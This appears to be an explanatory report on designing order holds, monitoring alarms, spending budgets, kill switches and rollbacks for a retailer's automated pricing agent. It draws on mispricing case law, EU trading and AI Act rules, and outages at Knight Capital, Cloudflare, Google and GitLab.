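Fifteen years earlier, the same court, the Singapore Court of Appeal, had ruled for the seller in *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005), a case much closer to the mispriced kettle. In January 2003, an employee of a related company was working on a training template and accidentally changed the price of a laser printer from S$3,854 to S$66 on three websites. The seller did not notice for almost five days, until a prospective customer asked whether the price was right. By then, 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. The seller took the printer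 off the websites and told the buyers the next day that it would not honour the orders.

Six buyers sued. Both sides accepted that a contract ordinarily arose once the automated system had recorded an order as successful, so the court had to decide whether the buyers had known the price was a mistake. They had ordered in the small hours, after telling one another about the price. When a friend suggested to one buyer that it was a mistake, he wrote that he would buy "as many as I can!" Others looked up the usual price, about US$2,000, and one ordered 760 printers. The court held that the buyers had known of the mistake, so the contracts were void.

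In Singapore, a contract isn't void merely because the buyer ought to have known about the error. A court may still set it aside if the buyer also behaved improperly, for instance by suspecting an error and deliberately keeping quiet. The seller won, but not until two years after the error, and the court awarded it only two-thirds of its trial costs because its other defences had failed.

The two outcomes are consistent, because the printer buyers knew of the error and B2C2's programmer did not. By the same reasoning, an order for 100 kettles at $4 would be easier to cancel than an order for one, because someone buying a single kettle might believe the price was a promotion. Orders at $35.71 would probably stand, because hardly anyone would suspect a mistake at that price. Someone who programs a bot to buy anything listed at 90% off may well have pricing errors in mind, and a Singapore court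 could treat that as knowledge. *Quoine* leaves open whose knowledge counts when a learned model or a language model makes the contract, because the ruling is about deterministic programs.

The law differs in other countries. The *Digilandmall* judgment describes Canadian courts as more willing to grant relief when a buyer ought to have known of the error. According to the *Quoine* judgment, English authorities tend to deny that courts have the additional power, recognised in Singapore, to set contracts aside, and Australian courts treat the matter on a different legal basis. Consumer protection law may impose further limits. A retailer needs local legal advice before an incident. *Quoine* also suggests putting any right to cancel in terms that customers can see before they order.

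### Reducing what the retailer cannot undo

An order hold is a planned delay between an order and its dispatch, which gives staff time to look for errors while the retailer still has the goods. In Tallam's architecture, an action can be stopped without compensation only until it leaves the company's own systems. An order reaches that point twice, legally when the contract forms and physically when the goods ship. In *Digilandmall*, a contract ordinarily arose when the system recorded an order as successful, long before any printer needed to leave the warehouse. During a hold, the system should therefore record the order only as received, and the first email should say that the retailer will confirm it later. Whether this postpones the contract depends on local law.

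The hold must outlast the time it takes to notice an error and find the affected orders. If staff notice the $4 kettle at 14:10 and have a list of orders by 14:40, the first order, placed at 14:01, must be held for at least 39 minutes. A one-hour hold would leave some margin, but if orders arrive evenly around the clock and the carrier collects once a day, about 4% of orders would miss that day's collection. Each day, a retailer with 5,000 orders would delay about 200 of them by a day to guard against a rare mistake. A general hold is also impractical for hot food or downloads, which customers expect immediately.

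Holding only suspicious orders inconveniences honest customers much less. The retailer could hold an order if its price is below the cost stored with the approved price, or more than 30% below the approved price. The $4 kettle fails both tests. The $35.71 kettle passes both, but the retailer loses only $4.29 of revenue per sale.

A person then reviews the held orders. If 1% of 5,000 daily orders are for goods that the retailer deliberately sells at such low prices, and each takes three minutes to review, those orders add two and a half hours of work a day. Approving clearance prices in advance would avoid most of this work and spare customers an unnecessary delay.

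Quantity limits reduce the loss when nobody is awake to review orders. The six buyers in *Digilandmall* ordered 1,606 printers between them, according to *Unilateral Mistake at Common Law and in Equity*, a law-journal article on the case. They were fewer than 1% of the buyers but ordered 39% of the printers. A limit of two per customer would have cut the total from 4,086 to at most 1,568. Buyers can get round a limit by using other people's names, and one of the six ordered 330 printers on his brother's behalf.

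A strict limit on order quantity inconveniences customers with an ordinary reason to buy several, such as a hotel that needs 12 kettles. The retailer can let them order freely at the approved price and apply the limit only when the current price is far below the approved one. The hotel would then have to contact the retailer only if it wanted 12 kettles at an unusually large discount.

A customer whose order is held and then cancelled also loses time, since she may have stopped looking for a kettle elsewhere. The retailer should set a deadline, perhaps the end of the next working day, and honour any order it hasn't reviewed by then. Honouring an order for a single kettle may be better anyway, because it costs the retailer $24, and cancelling with a $10 voucher saves only $14 of that, before counting staff time and the customer's annoyance.

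## Who or what should trigger the rollback, and how quickly?

A wrong price costs the retailer money for as long as customers can order at it. On any one channel, the loss is roughly:

**loss = orders per hour × loss per order × (detection time + decision time + propagation time)**

Detection time, decision time and propagation time are all measured in hours. Detection time runs from when the wrong price reaches the channel until a person or a program notices it. Decision time then runs until somebody issues the command, and propagation time runs from the command until the channel shows the right price again.

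In the kettle example, the web shop shows $4 from 14:01. The employee notices at 14:10 and acts at once. The right price is back at 14:11. Customers order 360 kettles an hour at the $4 price, and the retailer loses $24 on each. The loss is 360 × $24 × (9 + 0 + 1)/60 = $1,440, or $144 a minute.

### Which of the three times is cheapest to cut

Few employees would reset a retailer's prices without asking anyone. Suppose this employee has to find a manager, who takes 20 minutes to agree, so the wrong price lasts 30 minutes. The table shows how much the retailer would save on the web shop by shortening each of the three times.

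| Change | Detection | Decision | Propagation | Kettles sold at $4 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 min | 20 min | 1 min | 180 | $4,320 |
| The employee may act alone | 9 min | 2 min | 1 min | 72 | $1,728 |
| A program checks prices every minute | 1 min | 20 min | 1 min | 132 | $3,168 |
| Corrections travel twice as fast | 9 min | 20 min | 0.5 min | 177 | $4,248 |
| The employee may act alone, and a program checks prices | 1 min | 2 min | 1 min | 24 | $576 |

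Decision time is the easiest to cut. A written rule that the person on duty may run the command takes little more than a meeting to set up, and it saves $2,592 in this one incident. A program that checks prices takes some work to build and will raise false alarms. Propagation time is the hardest to change, because much of it depends on the marketplace and the maker of the shelf labels. Faster propagation would reduce the loss only if it applied to corrections alone, since speeding up every update would also make the faulty price arrive sooner.

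A quick decision has a second benefit on slow channels. The marketplace doesn't show the $4 price until 14:15, so a command issued at 14:12 may still stop the faulty update while it is in the retailer's own queue. A manager who doesn't agree until 14:30 is too late to keep the price from appearing.

Detection matters most at night. The error at 6pm.com lasted from midnight until around six in the morning, and a rule about who may trigger a rollback doesn't help while everyone is asleep.

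The formula assumes that orders arrive at a constant rate, which is rarely true for long. The retailer has 500 kettles, so at 360 an hour they would sell out after 83 minutes and the loss would stop at $12,000. Orders may also speed up before then because buyers tell one another about the price, as they did with the S$66 printers in Singapore. If orders doubled every ten minutes, about half of the first hour's orders would come in its last ten minutes. A slow response can therefore cost much more than the formula's result if the retailer estimates the order rate from the first few minutes of sales.

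### Signals worth watching

A monitoring program needs signals that don't depend on the agent or on the data the agent uses. The thresholds below are starting points for the invented retailer, which would have to adjust them to its own sales.

| Signal | Example threshold | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of products below cost | More than 80 of 40,000 products (0.2%) below the cost stored with the approved price | A supplier's file with costs a tenth of the true figure | Prices that are too high; the kettle at $35.71 |
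| Size of price moves | More than 400 products (1%) moving over 30% in one run | Large errors in either direction | Slow drift; an error in a single product |
| Sudden order volume | Ten orders in ten minutes for a product that normally sells two an hour | A single underpriced kettle | Prices that are too high |

The first two signals can go off before anyone orders. The order signal goes off only after customers have bought at the wrong price, but that happens quickly when the price is a real bargain. At six kettles a minute, the tenth order comes in less than two minutes, and by then the retailer has lost $240. The order signal is also the only one of the three that detects a single mispriced product.

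The program should read prices from the channels as well as from the central record. One seller on Amazon's British site saw a £9.99 product drop to £1.26 when no repricing software was running, and a check of the seller's own database might have found nothing wrong.

Customers are sometimes the first to notice an error. The Singapore printer seller learned of its mistake from a prospective buyer after almost five days. Customer-service staff hear from customers before anyone in the pricing department does, so they should be able to stop the agent themselves or at least reach, within a minute or two, somebody who can.

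### Why most alarms will be false

The invented agent runs every hour, or 8,760 times a year. Suppose four of those runs publish seriously wrong prices, and the alarm sounds on all four. It also sounds on 1% of the other runs, because of clearance sales, new product ranges or real price wars. That makes 88 false alarms and 4 real ones. The program classifies 99% of the normal runs correctly, but 22 of every 23 alarms are false because faulty runs are so rare.

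Staff who get many false alarms may stop reading them. They may also overlook a warning that doesn't look like an alarm. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the trading firm Knight Capital had automated emails in 2012 that mentioned an error, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them.

Requiring two signals to go off together reduces false alarms. If the second signal also goes off on all four faulty runs, but on only one in ten of the false alarms, about nine false alarms a year remain, and nearly a third of all alarms are real. This helps less if the signals tend to be wrong at the same time. A clearance sale can set off all three signals, because it cuts many prices deeply, puts some below cost and draws many buyers. The retailer should enter planned sales in the approved price set beforehand, so that the program can ignore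 them.

### Human, automatic, or both

The retailer can leave everything to people, let the program roll prices back, or let the program stop the agent while a person decides whether to roll prices back. The choice depends largely on how much harm a false alarm would do under each arrangement.

Suppose a needless stop, which only delays some repricing, costs $50, and a needless rollback of the whole catalogue costs $1,000. The program takes a minute to detect a fault, a person on call takes 15 minutes to decide, and the web shop takes a minute to update. Each of the four faulty runs misprices the kettle, which costs $144 a minute. Without a program, staff need 30 minutes to correct the two daytime errors, and the two night-time errors last until the kettles sell out.

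| Who triggers | Loss from four real faults | Total with one signal (88 false alarms) | Total with two signals (9 false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | $32,640 | $32,640 | $32,640 |
| Program rolls back | $1,152 | $89,152 | $10,152 |
| Program stops the agent, person decides on rollback | $9,792 | $14,192 | $10,242 |

People acting alone raise no false alarms here, so their total cost doesn't change. With one signal, the automatic rollback is by far the most expensive choice, even though it handles the real faults best. With two signals, it costs about as much as the automatic stop.

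The figures are invented, and a higher loss per minute would strengthen the case for the automatic rollback. The seller whom Fortune quoted about RepricerExpress lost about $375 a minute. At that rate, with two signals, the automatic rollback would cost $12,000 a year and the automatic stop about $26,000. With one signal, the automatic stop would still be much cheaper. A retailer that doesn't know its false-alarm rate can't tell which option would be cheaper, so it should begin with the automatic stop. It could get a first estimate of the rate by running the alarm for a few weeks without letting it trigger anything.

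The automatic stop is most valuable early in a faulty run. Suppose a bad file from a supplier affects 1,500 products, and the agent reprices them at a steady rate during a 20-minute run at three in the morning. A stop after two minutes leaves 150 wrong prices instead of 1,500.

But those 150 prices stay wrong until somebody acts. The program can limit the damage by also taking products off sale when their price is far below the stored cost. If the alarm is false and the kettle is really selling for $40, taking it off sale loses the retailer two sales an hour, worth $24 in margin. If the price is really $4, leaving it on sale costs $8,640 an hour. Taking the kettle off sale is worthwhile even if the chance of a real error is only 0.3%. If the person on call doesn't answer the phone, the kettle stays off sale until morning, which costs very little.

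For medicines and baby food, the program could instead restore the emergency price that the retailer approved in advance.

Prices that are too high are less urgent. A kettle priced at $400 probably won't sell, so the retailer loses the same $24 an hour as it would if the kettle were off sale. Fixing the price can usually wait until morning, unless an emergency price limit applies or the error affects a large part of the catalogue.

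### A budget that stops the agent

A fixed budget is a simpler trigger than a statistical alarm, and the best recent evidence for using one comes from supply chains. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents in the Beer Game, a classic management exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next supplier up the chain. They pay for excess stock and for orders they can't fill on time. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and deliveries take about two weeks, so players who run short often order far too much.

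In one version, each agent had a fixed budget and could not order more than it could pay for. Total costs fell by 25% with GPT-5 mini, 39% with GPT-4o mini and 41% with Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B, which already performed well without a limit, the paper gives a reduction of 3% in one part and 22% in another. In the experiment with the 22% reduction, the limit also cut the worst result in 30 runs by 45%. The budget prevented the panic orders that agents placed when they ran out of stock, but it didn't make them better at planning.

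These experiments tested order quantities, not prices, in a simulation with models that are no longer among the strongest. A limit on prices might save more or less than the budget did. But the reason the budget helped probably applies to pricing too, because a few extreme decisions can also cause most of the damage there.

The models in the same paper also made different decisions under identical conditions. Over 30 runs of the game, GPT-5 mini had an average cost of 3,927 and a worst result of 8,644. Long and colleagues then took a majority vote among 10 or 100 answers from Qwen-3 4B, but its orders still varied substantially from run to run. If pricing agents behave similarly, asking the agent several times whether $4 is the right price for a kettle is a poor substitute for an outside check.

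For prices, the budget could limit how much the agent may give away. Each time a customer orders below the approved price, the program adds the difference to a running total. When the total reaches $500 in a day, it stops the agent and takes the underpriced products off sale. The kettle at $4 adds $36 per order, so the fourteenth order uses up the budget a little over two minutes after the wrong price appears. This trigger doesn't require a forecast of normal sales or any cost data.

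The budget doesn't catch every pricing error. The kettle at $35.71 adds only $4.29 per order, or about $206 a day at two sales an hour, so it never reaches the limit. Overpriced goods add nothing to the total. Long and colleagues also warn that a loose limit gives little protection, while a tight one stops the agent from responding to real changes. A $500 budget would be too tight for a retailer whose agent often has good reasons to discount $10,000 worth of goods a day. That retailer could set a separate budget for each category, or count only discounts beyond what the agent normally gives.

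### Who must be able to stop a trading algorithm

Securities trading has detailed rules on who must be able to stop an algorithm, and retailers can borrow from them. The rules don't cover ordinary retail pricing because EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in financial instruments, as Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains.

The main text is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6. Its Article 12 requires an investment firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders, including those from individual traders, trading desks and clients, on any or all trading venues. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without that information, it could cancel all its orders but not only those from a faulty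 algorithm. A retailer with several pricing agents needs the same information for every price.

An unexecuted order is an offer that nobody has accepted. Cancelling it withdraws the offer without restoring an earlier price, so the closest retail equivalent is taking the kettle off sale. Article 12 doesn't require anything like a rollback, and it doesn't apply to trades the firm has already made.

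Article 2 requires compliance staff to have direct access to the kill functionality or be in contact at all times with someone who does. They must also understand in general how the algorithms work. If the firm outsources compliance, it must give the outside company the same access to information. The trader who can stop an algorithm may also profit from it, and so may hesitate. A retailer has the same problem if only the pricing team can stop the agent during a record sales day. Somebody outside that team, perhaps in finance, should be able to use the switch directly or reach the person on duty.

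Other articles of RTS 6 combine automatic and human control. Article 15 requires the trading system to switch off automatically after a set number of repeated executions of a strategy, and to stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. Article 16 requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk-control function to monitor trading in real time, with a monitoring system that raises alerts within five seconds of the event. A shop whose agent reprices once an hour doesn't need alerts that fast, but having a second person monitor the agent is useful however often it reprices.

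The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which oversees EU financial markets, does not require a firm to link its systems so that one button cancels every order (*Kill functionality*, 2017). A firm with several trading systems can use a mixture of procedures and switches suited to each, but a single decision must be able to bring about the immediate withdrawal of all orders, or any subset of them.

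For the invented retailer, that would allow separate switches for the web shop, the marketplace and the shelf labels, as long as one decision sets off all three. But separate switches take longer to use. If the employee needs three minutes to log in to each system and leaves the web shop until last, the kettle stays at $4 there for another six minutes before she starts logging in to it, which loses $864 at $144 a minute. A single command is better if the retailer can build one. Otherwise, staff should work through the switches in order of expected loss, highest first.

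The United Kingdom kept its own version of RTS 6, including the Article 12 duty, after leaving the EU, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. National authorities in the EU still vary in how they supervise algorithmic trading. ESMA (2026) published a briefing in February to make supervision more consistent in areas where it had diverged, including governance and outsourcing.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

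The EU's AI Act has a broader rule on human control, but it applies only to AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, which do not include ordinary retail pricing. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The provider must supply a high-risk system so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its limits and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so the necessary controls depend on the system.

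For a pricing agent, the power to reverse output is closer to a rollback than anything in RTS 6. The phrase "safe state" is also useful, because an agent that halts with the kettle still on sale at $4 has stopped, but hardly in a safe state. The state is much safer if the program also takes the kettle off sale.

The list of high-risk uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, mentions pricing only once, for AI systems used in risk assessment and pricing for individual people in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that predicts a risk group's annual medical costs, then adds expenses and a profit margin to set the premium. Software for handling claims falls outside this category, as does software that helps design life-insurance products without assessing or pricing individual cases. A supermarket that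 also sells life insurance might therefore need Article 14 controls for its insurance premiums but not for the prices of ordinary goods such as kettles.

The classification of borderline systems as high-risk could still change. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026) describes the Commission's classification guidelines as a draft, with a consultation that ran until June 23, 2026.

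Insurers have some time to prepare. The duties for the uses in Annex III apply from December 2, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. An amending regulation postponed them from August 2, 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that this regulation took effect on July 27, six days before the original date.

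Some systems may avoid the duties for longer. Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, applies the Act to a high-risk system already on the market or in service before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2, 2030. A private insurer that introduces a pricing model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore run it without the controls in Article 14.

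## What has happened when a rollback or kill switch had not been tested?

In several well-documented incidents, staff used an emergency measure that nobody had tried under those conditions, and it failed, made the problem worse or caused the incident. None of these incidents involved a pricing agent. They occurred in securities trading and large online services, where "rollback" usually means restoring earlier software or settings, not earlier prices.

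### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

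The software was an order router, which takes customers' orders and passes them on to exchanges, often in smaller pieces. Knight stopped using one of its functions, called Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once it had traded all the shares a customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program, which meant that Power Peg would have kept trading without end if switched on. Knight didn't retest it, so the fault stayed hidden for seven years.

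In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for the New York Stock Exchange's new program for small investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. "Yes" had once activated Power Peg and would now activate the new code. Knight installed the code in stages on its eight servers, but a technician missed one of the servers. No rule required a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed.

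Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent 97 automated emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". These could have revealed the mistake, but Knight's staff generally didn't review such emails.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades that morning, almost 19,000 per order. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others.

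Senior staff at Knight saw the positions growing as the market opened, but their monitoring tool displayed only completed trades and could not stop orders. It didn't show the limits on each account, so whoever was watching had to know them already, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The account where the trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. Another control limited how far an order's price could be from the market price, but it didn't apply to orders received before the opening, and all 212 orders were received before then.

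Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders sent to those servers then activated Power Peg there too. The SEC wrote in its order that this "worsened the problem" but did not state how much of the loss came from those seven servers.

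### Why the previous version was not safe

The technicians successfully restored the seven servers' earlier software. That software had been harmless in July only because no orders carried the flag.

| | Seven servers | Eighth server | Do new orders carry the flag? | Where Power Peg runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the installation | Old code | Old code | No | Nowhere |
| August 1, market opening | New code | Old code | Yes | Eighth server |
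| After the technicians removed the new code | Old code | Old code | Yes | All eight servers |

The first and last rows show the same software on every server. Only the orders differ, and the technicians hadn't changed those. To return to a safe state, they would also have had to stop flagged orders from reaching the router. Disconnecting the router from the market would have been simpler because it didn't require knowing the cause. The SEC criticised Knight for not giving its technicians clear guidance on when to do that.

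A pricing agent could fail in the same way. Suppose the kettle's supplier switched from sending costs in cents to sending them in dollars in June, and the retailer updated its agent to match. If staff restore May's version of the agent in August, the old version reads the cost of 28 as 28 cents, divides it by 0.7 and publishes a price of $0.40.

Restoring an approved price set avoids this fault, because no old code calculates prices. But the program that sends the restored prices can also be out of date. If the marketplace starts requiring prices in cents and the retailer updates only the program it uses every hour, the rollback will send "40" for the kettle and put it on sale for 40 cents.

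Knight is the most expensive of these cases, but it is stronger evidence that an earlier version can be dangerous after the system around it has changed than it is for testing rollbacks. Knight improvised the removal of the new code, and a rehearsal would have exposed the danger only if it had included flagged orders. The SEC names earlier and simpler precautions, such as having a second person check the installation or retesting Power Peg in 2005.

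Knight had also reviewed its controls. In the press release announcing a $12 million penalty, the SEC (2013) said that Knight had largely listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A retailer could make the same mistake by confirming that its rollback restores prices under normal conditions but not testing it while the agent is still publishing wrong prices.

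### A kill switch on a new kind of rule

Cloudflare delivers and protects web traffic for other companies' sites. On December 5, 2025, its engineers used a kill switch on a type of rule they had never used it on before. For about 25 minutes, visitors got error messages instead of pages on sites that account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles (Cloudflare, 2025).

Cloudflare's firewall checks each request to a website against a list of rules. Most rules take a simple action, such as blocking or logging the request, but an "execute" rule runs a second list of rules and collects the results. Cloudflare's engineers were enlarging a memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. An internal testing tool, which ran through an execute rule, couldn't handle the larger buffer, so the engineers decided to turn the tool off.

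The kill switch correctly skipped the rule, but a later line in the program still tried to read the rule's results. There were none, so the program produced an error. This fault had been in the code for many years.

The engineers followed the standard procedure and had good reason to trust the kill switch, which had helped in earlier incidents. But none of those incidents involved an execute rule, so the earlier uses had never reached the faulty line. The engineers also weren't in an emergency, because the testing tool had no effect on customers and leaving it broken for a day would probably have done little harm.

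The rollback, however, worked. Automatic alerts led the company to declare an incident at 8:50, three minutes after the change. Engineers reversed the change at 9:11, 24 minutes after it was made, and all traffic was back to normal a minute later. Cloudflare writes that it identified the problem shortly after the change, but it doesn't explain why the reversal took that long.

A retailer's kill switch could have a similar gap. Suppose the web shop sells a kettle and a toaster as a bundle and adds up their current prices at checkout. The kill switch marks both prices as "held", which works for each product on its own. If the program that adds up the bundle can't read that mark, customers will get an error when they try to pay. A test using 100 single products would pass without revealing this error.

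Cloudflare now releases most settings changes gradually, including control flags like the one behind this outage, and a monitoring system reverses them if problems appear. For a retailer, gradual release would limit the damage from a faulty kill switch but would also slow down a working one, at a cost of $144 a minute in the kettle example. Testing the switch beforehand gives some of the same protection without the delay.

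### An exercise at Google

*Emergency Response*, a chapter of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, describes an outage that began as an exercise. Engineers blocked all access to one test database out of a hundred to find out which services had hidden dependencies on it. Within minutes, employees and outside users lost access to key systems.

The engineers called off the exercise and tried to reverse the permissions change, but failed. They then used a method they had already tested to restore access to copies of the database, while developers corrected a fault in a shared software library. Everyone had access again within an hour. According to the chapter, the rollback procedures were flawed because nobody had tried them in a test environment, which "lengthened the outage".

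This incident is the closest one here to a comparison between untested and tested methods, because the same team tried both on the same problem that afternoon. It is still only one incident, and the tested method was only part of the fix because other teams were also reconfiguring their systems to avoid the database.

The same chapter describes a rollback that worked well. A change to the settings of an anti-abuse system made almost all of Google's public services crash repeatedly. Within five minutes, the engineer who had released the change reversed it with another, and services began to recover, although some took up to an hour. Reversing the change was itself a change of settings, which Google's engineers make constantly, so they had practised the method often without calling it a test.

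*Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, describes another emergency measure that backfired at Google. During a 15-minute worldwide outage of YouTube in 2016, engineers tried a risky procedure to reduce the load on the system, but it set off a chain of further failures instead of ending the outage. Walcer and colleagues conclude that staff should test such measures fully before an emergency, to learn whether they work and how to carry them out.

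### GitLab's missing backups

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and manage their projects. On January 31, 2017, an engineer meant to empty a standby database but ran the command on the main one. The engineer stopped it after a second or two, but about 300 gigabytes were already gone. Staff had already wiped the standby database while trying to repair it, so they looked for a backup.

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that a program was supposed to save a backup every 24 hours, but the storage space for these backups was empty. The program's server used version 9.2 of the backup tool, while the database was version 9.6, so every attempt ended in an error. Each error triggered an email, but the receiving mail server rejected these emails because they lacked the required authentication. GitLab hadn't turned on its cloud provider's disk snapshots,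 another kind of backup, for the database servers because staff assumed that the other methods were enough.

GitLab lost less data than it might have because an engineer happened to copy the main database into a test environment about six hours before the deletion, for an unrelated experiment. The next most recent copy was almost 24 hours old. Restoring the newer copy took around 18 hours because the test environment used slow disks. GitLab permanently lost about six hours of changes, including at least 5,000 projects and 700 user accounts.

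Both copies came from a process that refreshed the test environment every day. Engineers who worked in that environment would probably have noticed if the refreshes had stopped. Nobody used the official backups, so nobody noticed they were missing. GitLab says the backups were not tested regularly because no one was responsible for testing them.

A retailer that saves an approved price set every night could be in the same position. If the nightly program fails in March and its warnings go to an employee who left in February, the newest saved set will be five months old by August. The retailer would discover this the first time it tested a restore.

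### Faults from the start and faults that develop later

An emergency control rarely runs, while the systems around it keep changing. Knight's Power Peg is the clearest example. It presumably worked in 2003, and even a thorough test in 2004 would have found nothing wrong, because it broke in 2005, when Knight moved the counter. It did no harm until 2012.

By contrast, published accounts suggest that Cloudflare's kill switch had never worked on an execute rule and that Google's rollback procedure was flawed from the beginning. One realistic test before use would probably have been enough to reveal each fault. GitLab's backups may never have worked, or may have worked at first and later stopped. The postmortem doesn't specify which.

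A test before launch finds only the faults that exist on that day. Any later change to the price store, the marketplace or the staff can introduce a new fault, and the longer a control goes unused, the more of these changes accumulate.

Databases often cause this problem. Google Cloud explains that a new release may change a database's structure, for instance by adding a column. If engineers then restore the old program, it has to work with a structure it wasn't written for or tested with. In *Botched Releases*, Kerzazi and Adams give a fictional scenario based on real events at a company with a large e-commerce application. Errors appear in the checkout after a release, but the release manager can't roll back because scripts have already changed the database. The team instead adds some missing settings, which fixes the fault in three minutes. Kerzazi and Adams also note that rolling back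 empties the caches, so the old version may be slow for a while.

These findings complicate the advice to keep the rollback separate from the agent. A separate login and route to the marketplace keep working when the agent's own connection is faulty or compromised. But an expired password on the separate login goes unnoticed until an emergency, while an expired agent password makes the hourly run fail, so somebody notices the same day.

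The retailer can reduce this risk by sending the rollback through the simple program that already sends the agent's hourly prices, much as Google's engineer reversed a setting through the ordinary channel. That program is used daily and is outside the agent, so a faulty agent can't corrupt it. The separate route then becomes a backup, which still needs regular drills.

### How often do rollbacks succeed?

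No public study appears to count how often attempted rollbacks work, or to compare tested rollbacks with untested ones. *Failures and Fixes* (Sillito and Kutomi, 2020) comes closest to a count. It analysed 30 software incidents, 15 described by engineers in interviews and 15 taken from published reports.

Rollbacks helped resolve five of the incidents. In a sixth, an engineer started a rollback but gave up because bad data left in a cache made the old version look faulty too. In a seventh, reversing a faulty setting produced a combination of settings that nobody had tested together, and the system failed again. This resembles what happened at Knight.

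Five of the seven known attempts succeeded (about 71%), but seven is too few to give a reliable success rate, and there may have been other attempts that nobody mentioned. The engineers tended to describe memorable incidents, and companies publish reports mainly on serious ones. Sillito and Kutomi say they aren't trying to generalise statistically. One of their incidents is evidently the GitLab outage, so the study isn't entirely independent of the cases above.

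Only one of the five successful rollbacks was a simple return to the previous version. The other four also required staff to delete log files, clear caches, add capacity or switch features back on. One incident began when somebody accidentally rolled back to settings that were 12 months old, and several services failed. In another, engineers decided against a rollback because they didn't see how the recent change could have caused the problem, but they later concluded that a rollback would have solved it.

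*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) gives a more precise figure: engineers ended 15.2% of the incidents with a rollback (8.9% by restoring software and 6.3% by restoring settings). This shows that rollbacks are a common remedy, and the study also describes them as efficient, but the figure doesn't measure how often they fail. If engineers tried a rollback without success and then repaired the code, the incident would presumably count as a code repair.

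Slack, the workplace messaging company, says that many of its automatic rollbacks limited the effect on customers to less than ten minutes. Companies seldom publish separate reports on successes like these, because brief problems need little explanation.

Rollbacks can look much less reliable than they are if companies report failures more often than successes. Suppose companies carry out 1,000 rollbacks in a year and 10 of them fail. If companies publish reports on half of the failures and one in 200 of the successes, the public will see five failures and about five successes. About half of the published rollbacks will have failed, although the true failure rate is 1%.

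### What this means for a retailer

The published failures show that a control can look sound for years and still have a serious fault, though they can't show how likely a retailer's rollback is to fail. Testing would have helped more in some cases than in others. At GitLab, one attempt to restore a backup would have revealed that there weren't any. At Cloudflare, one trial on an execute rule would very likely have produced the error, because the fault didn't depend on chance or heavy traffic. Google's own engineers blame the lack of testing. It is less certain that a test would have helped Knight.

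Restoring prices may be less risky than restoring software, because it only replaces one set of prices with another, and the sales channels already receive new prices every hour. But the retailer doesn't control the marketplace, which can change its price format or limits without the retailer's approval.

The size of a rollback can also cause trouble. If a normal hourly run changes 2,000 prices and a full rollback sends 40,000, the rollback is 20 times the connection's usual load. In 11 of the 30 incidents Sillito and Kutomi studied, the trouble started when a system exceeded a limit, often one that its engineers didn't know about or weren't watching.

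Tests also carry risks. Google's outage started with a test, and Knight lost money in 2011 after a recovery test left test data in use. A retailer therefore needs a rough idea of a test's benefits to weigh against those risks.

In the kettle example, a working rollback limits the loss to $1,440. If the rollback fails and staff find no other way to correct the price, all 500 kettles sell at $4 and the retailer loses $12,000, which is $10,560 more. If a test costs $500 in staff time and the retailer expects to need the rollback at least once, the test pays for itself if it has about a 5% chance of finding a fault that would have made that rollback fail. Nobody has measured this chance for retail prices, but 5% seems a cautious estimate for a rollback that has never run against the real marketplace. If a supplier's faulty file affects 1,500 products, a much lower chance would justify the test.

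## What should a rollback test before launch consist of?

In a rollback test, staff apply prices they know are wrong, issue the rollback command, and measure how long each channel takes to show the approved prices again. The hypothetical retailer with 40,000 products can run this test first in an isolated copy of its systems, then with the real agent blocked from publishing, and then on a few live products. Each stage can expose faults that the previous one missed, but it also costs more.

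### From an isolated copy to live products

The isolated copy holds all the real products and approved price sets, along with the programs that send prices out. Simple programs imitate the web shop, the marketplace and the shelf labels, and the copy has no passwords for the real ones. Staff plant 1,700 wrong prices and keep a list of them: 1,500 are a tenth of the right price, 100 are ten times the right price, and 100 are 5% too low. The small errors matter because a read-back check that tolerates small differences would miss them.

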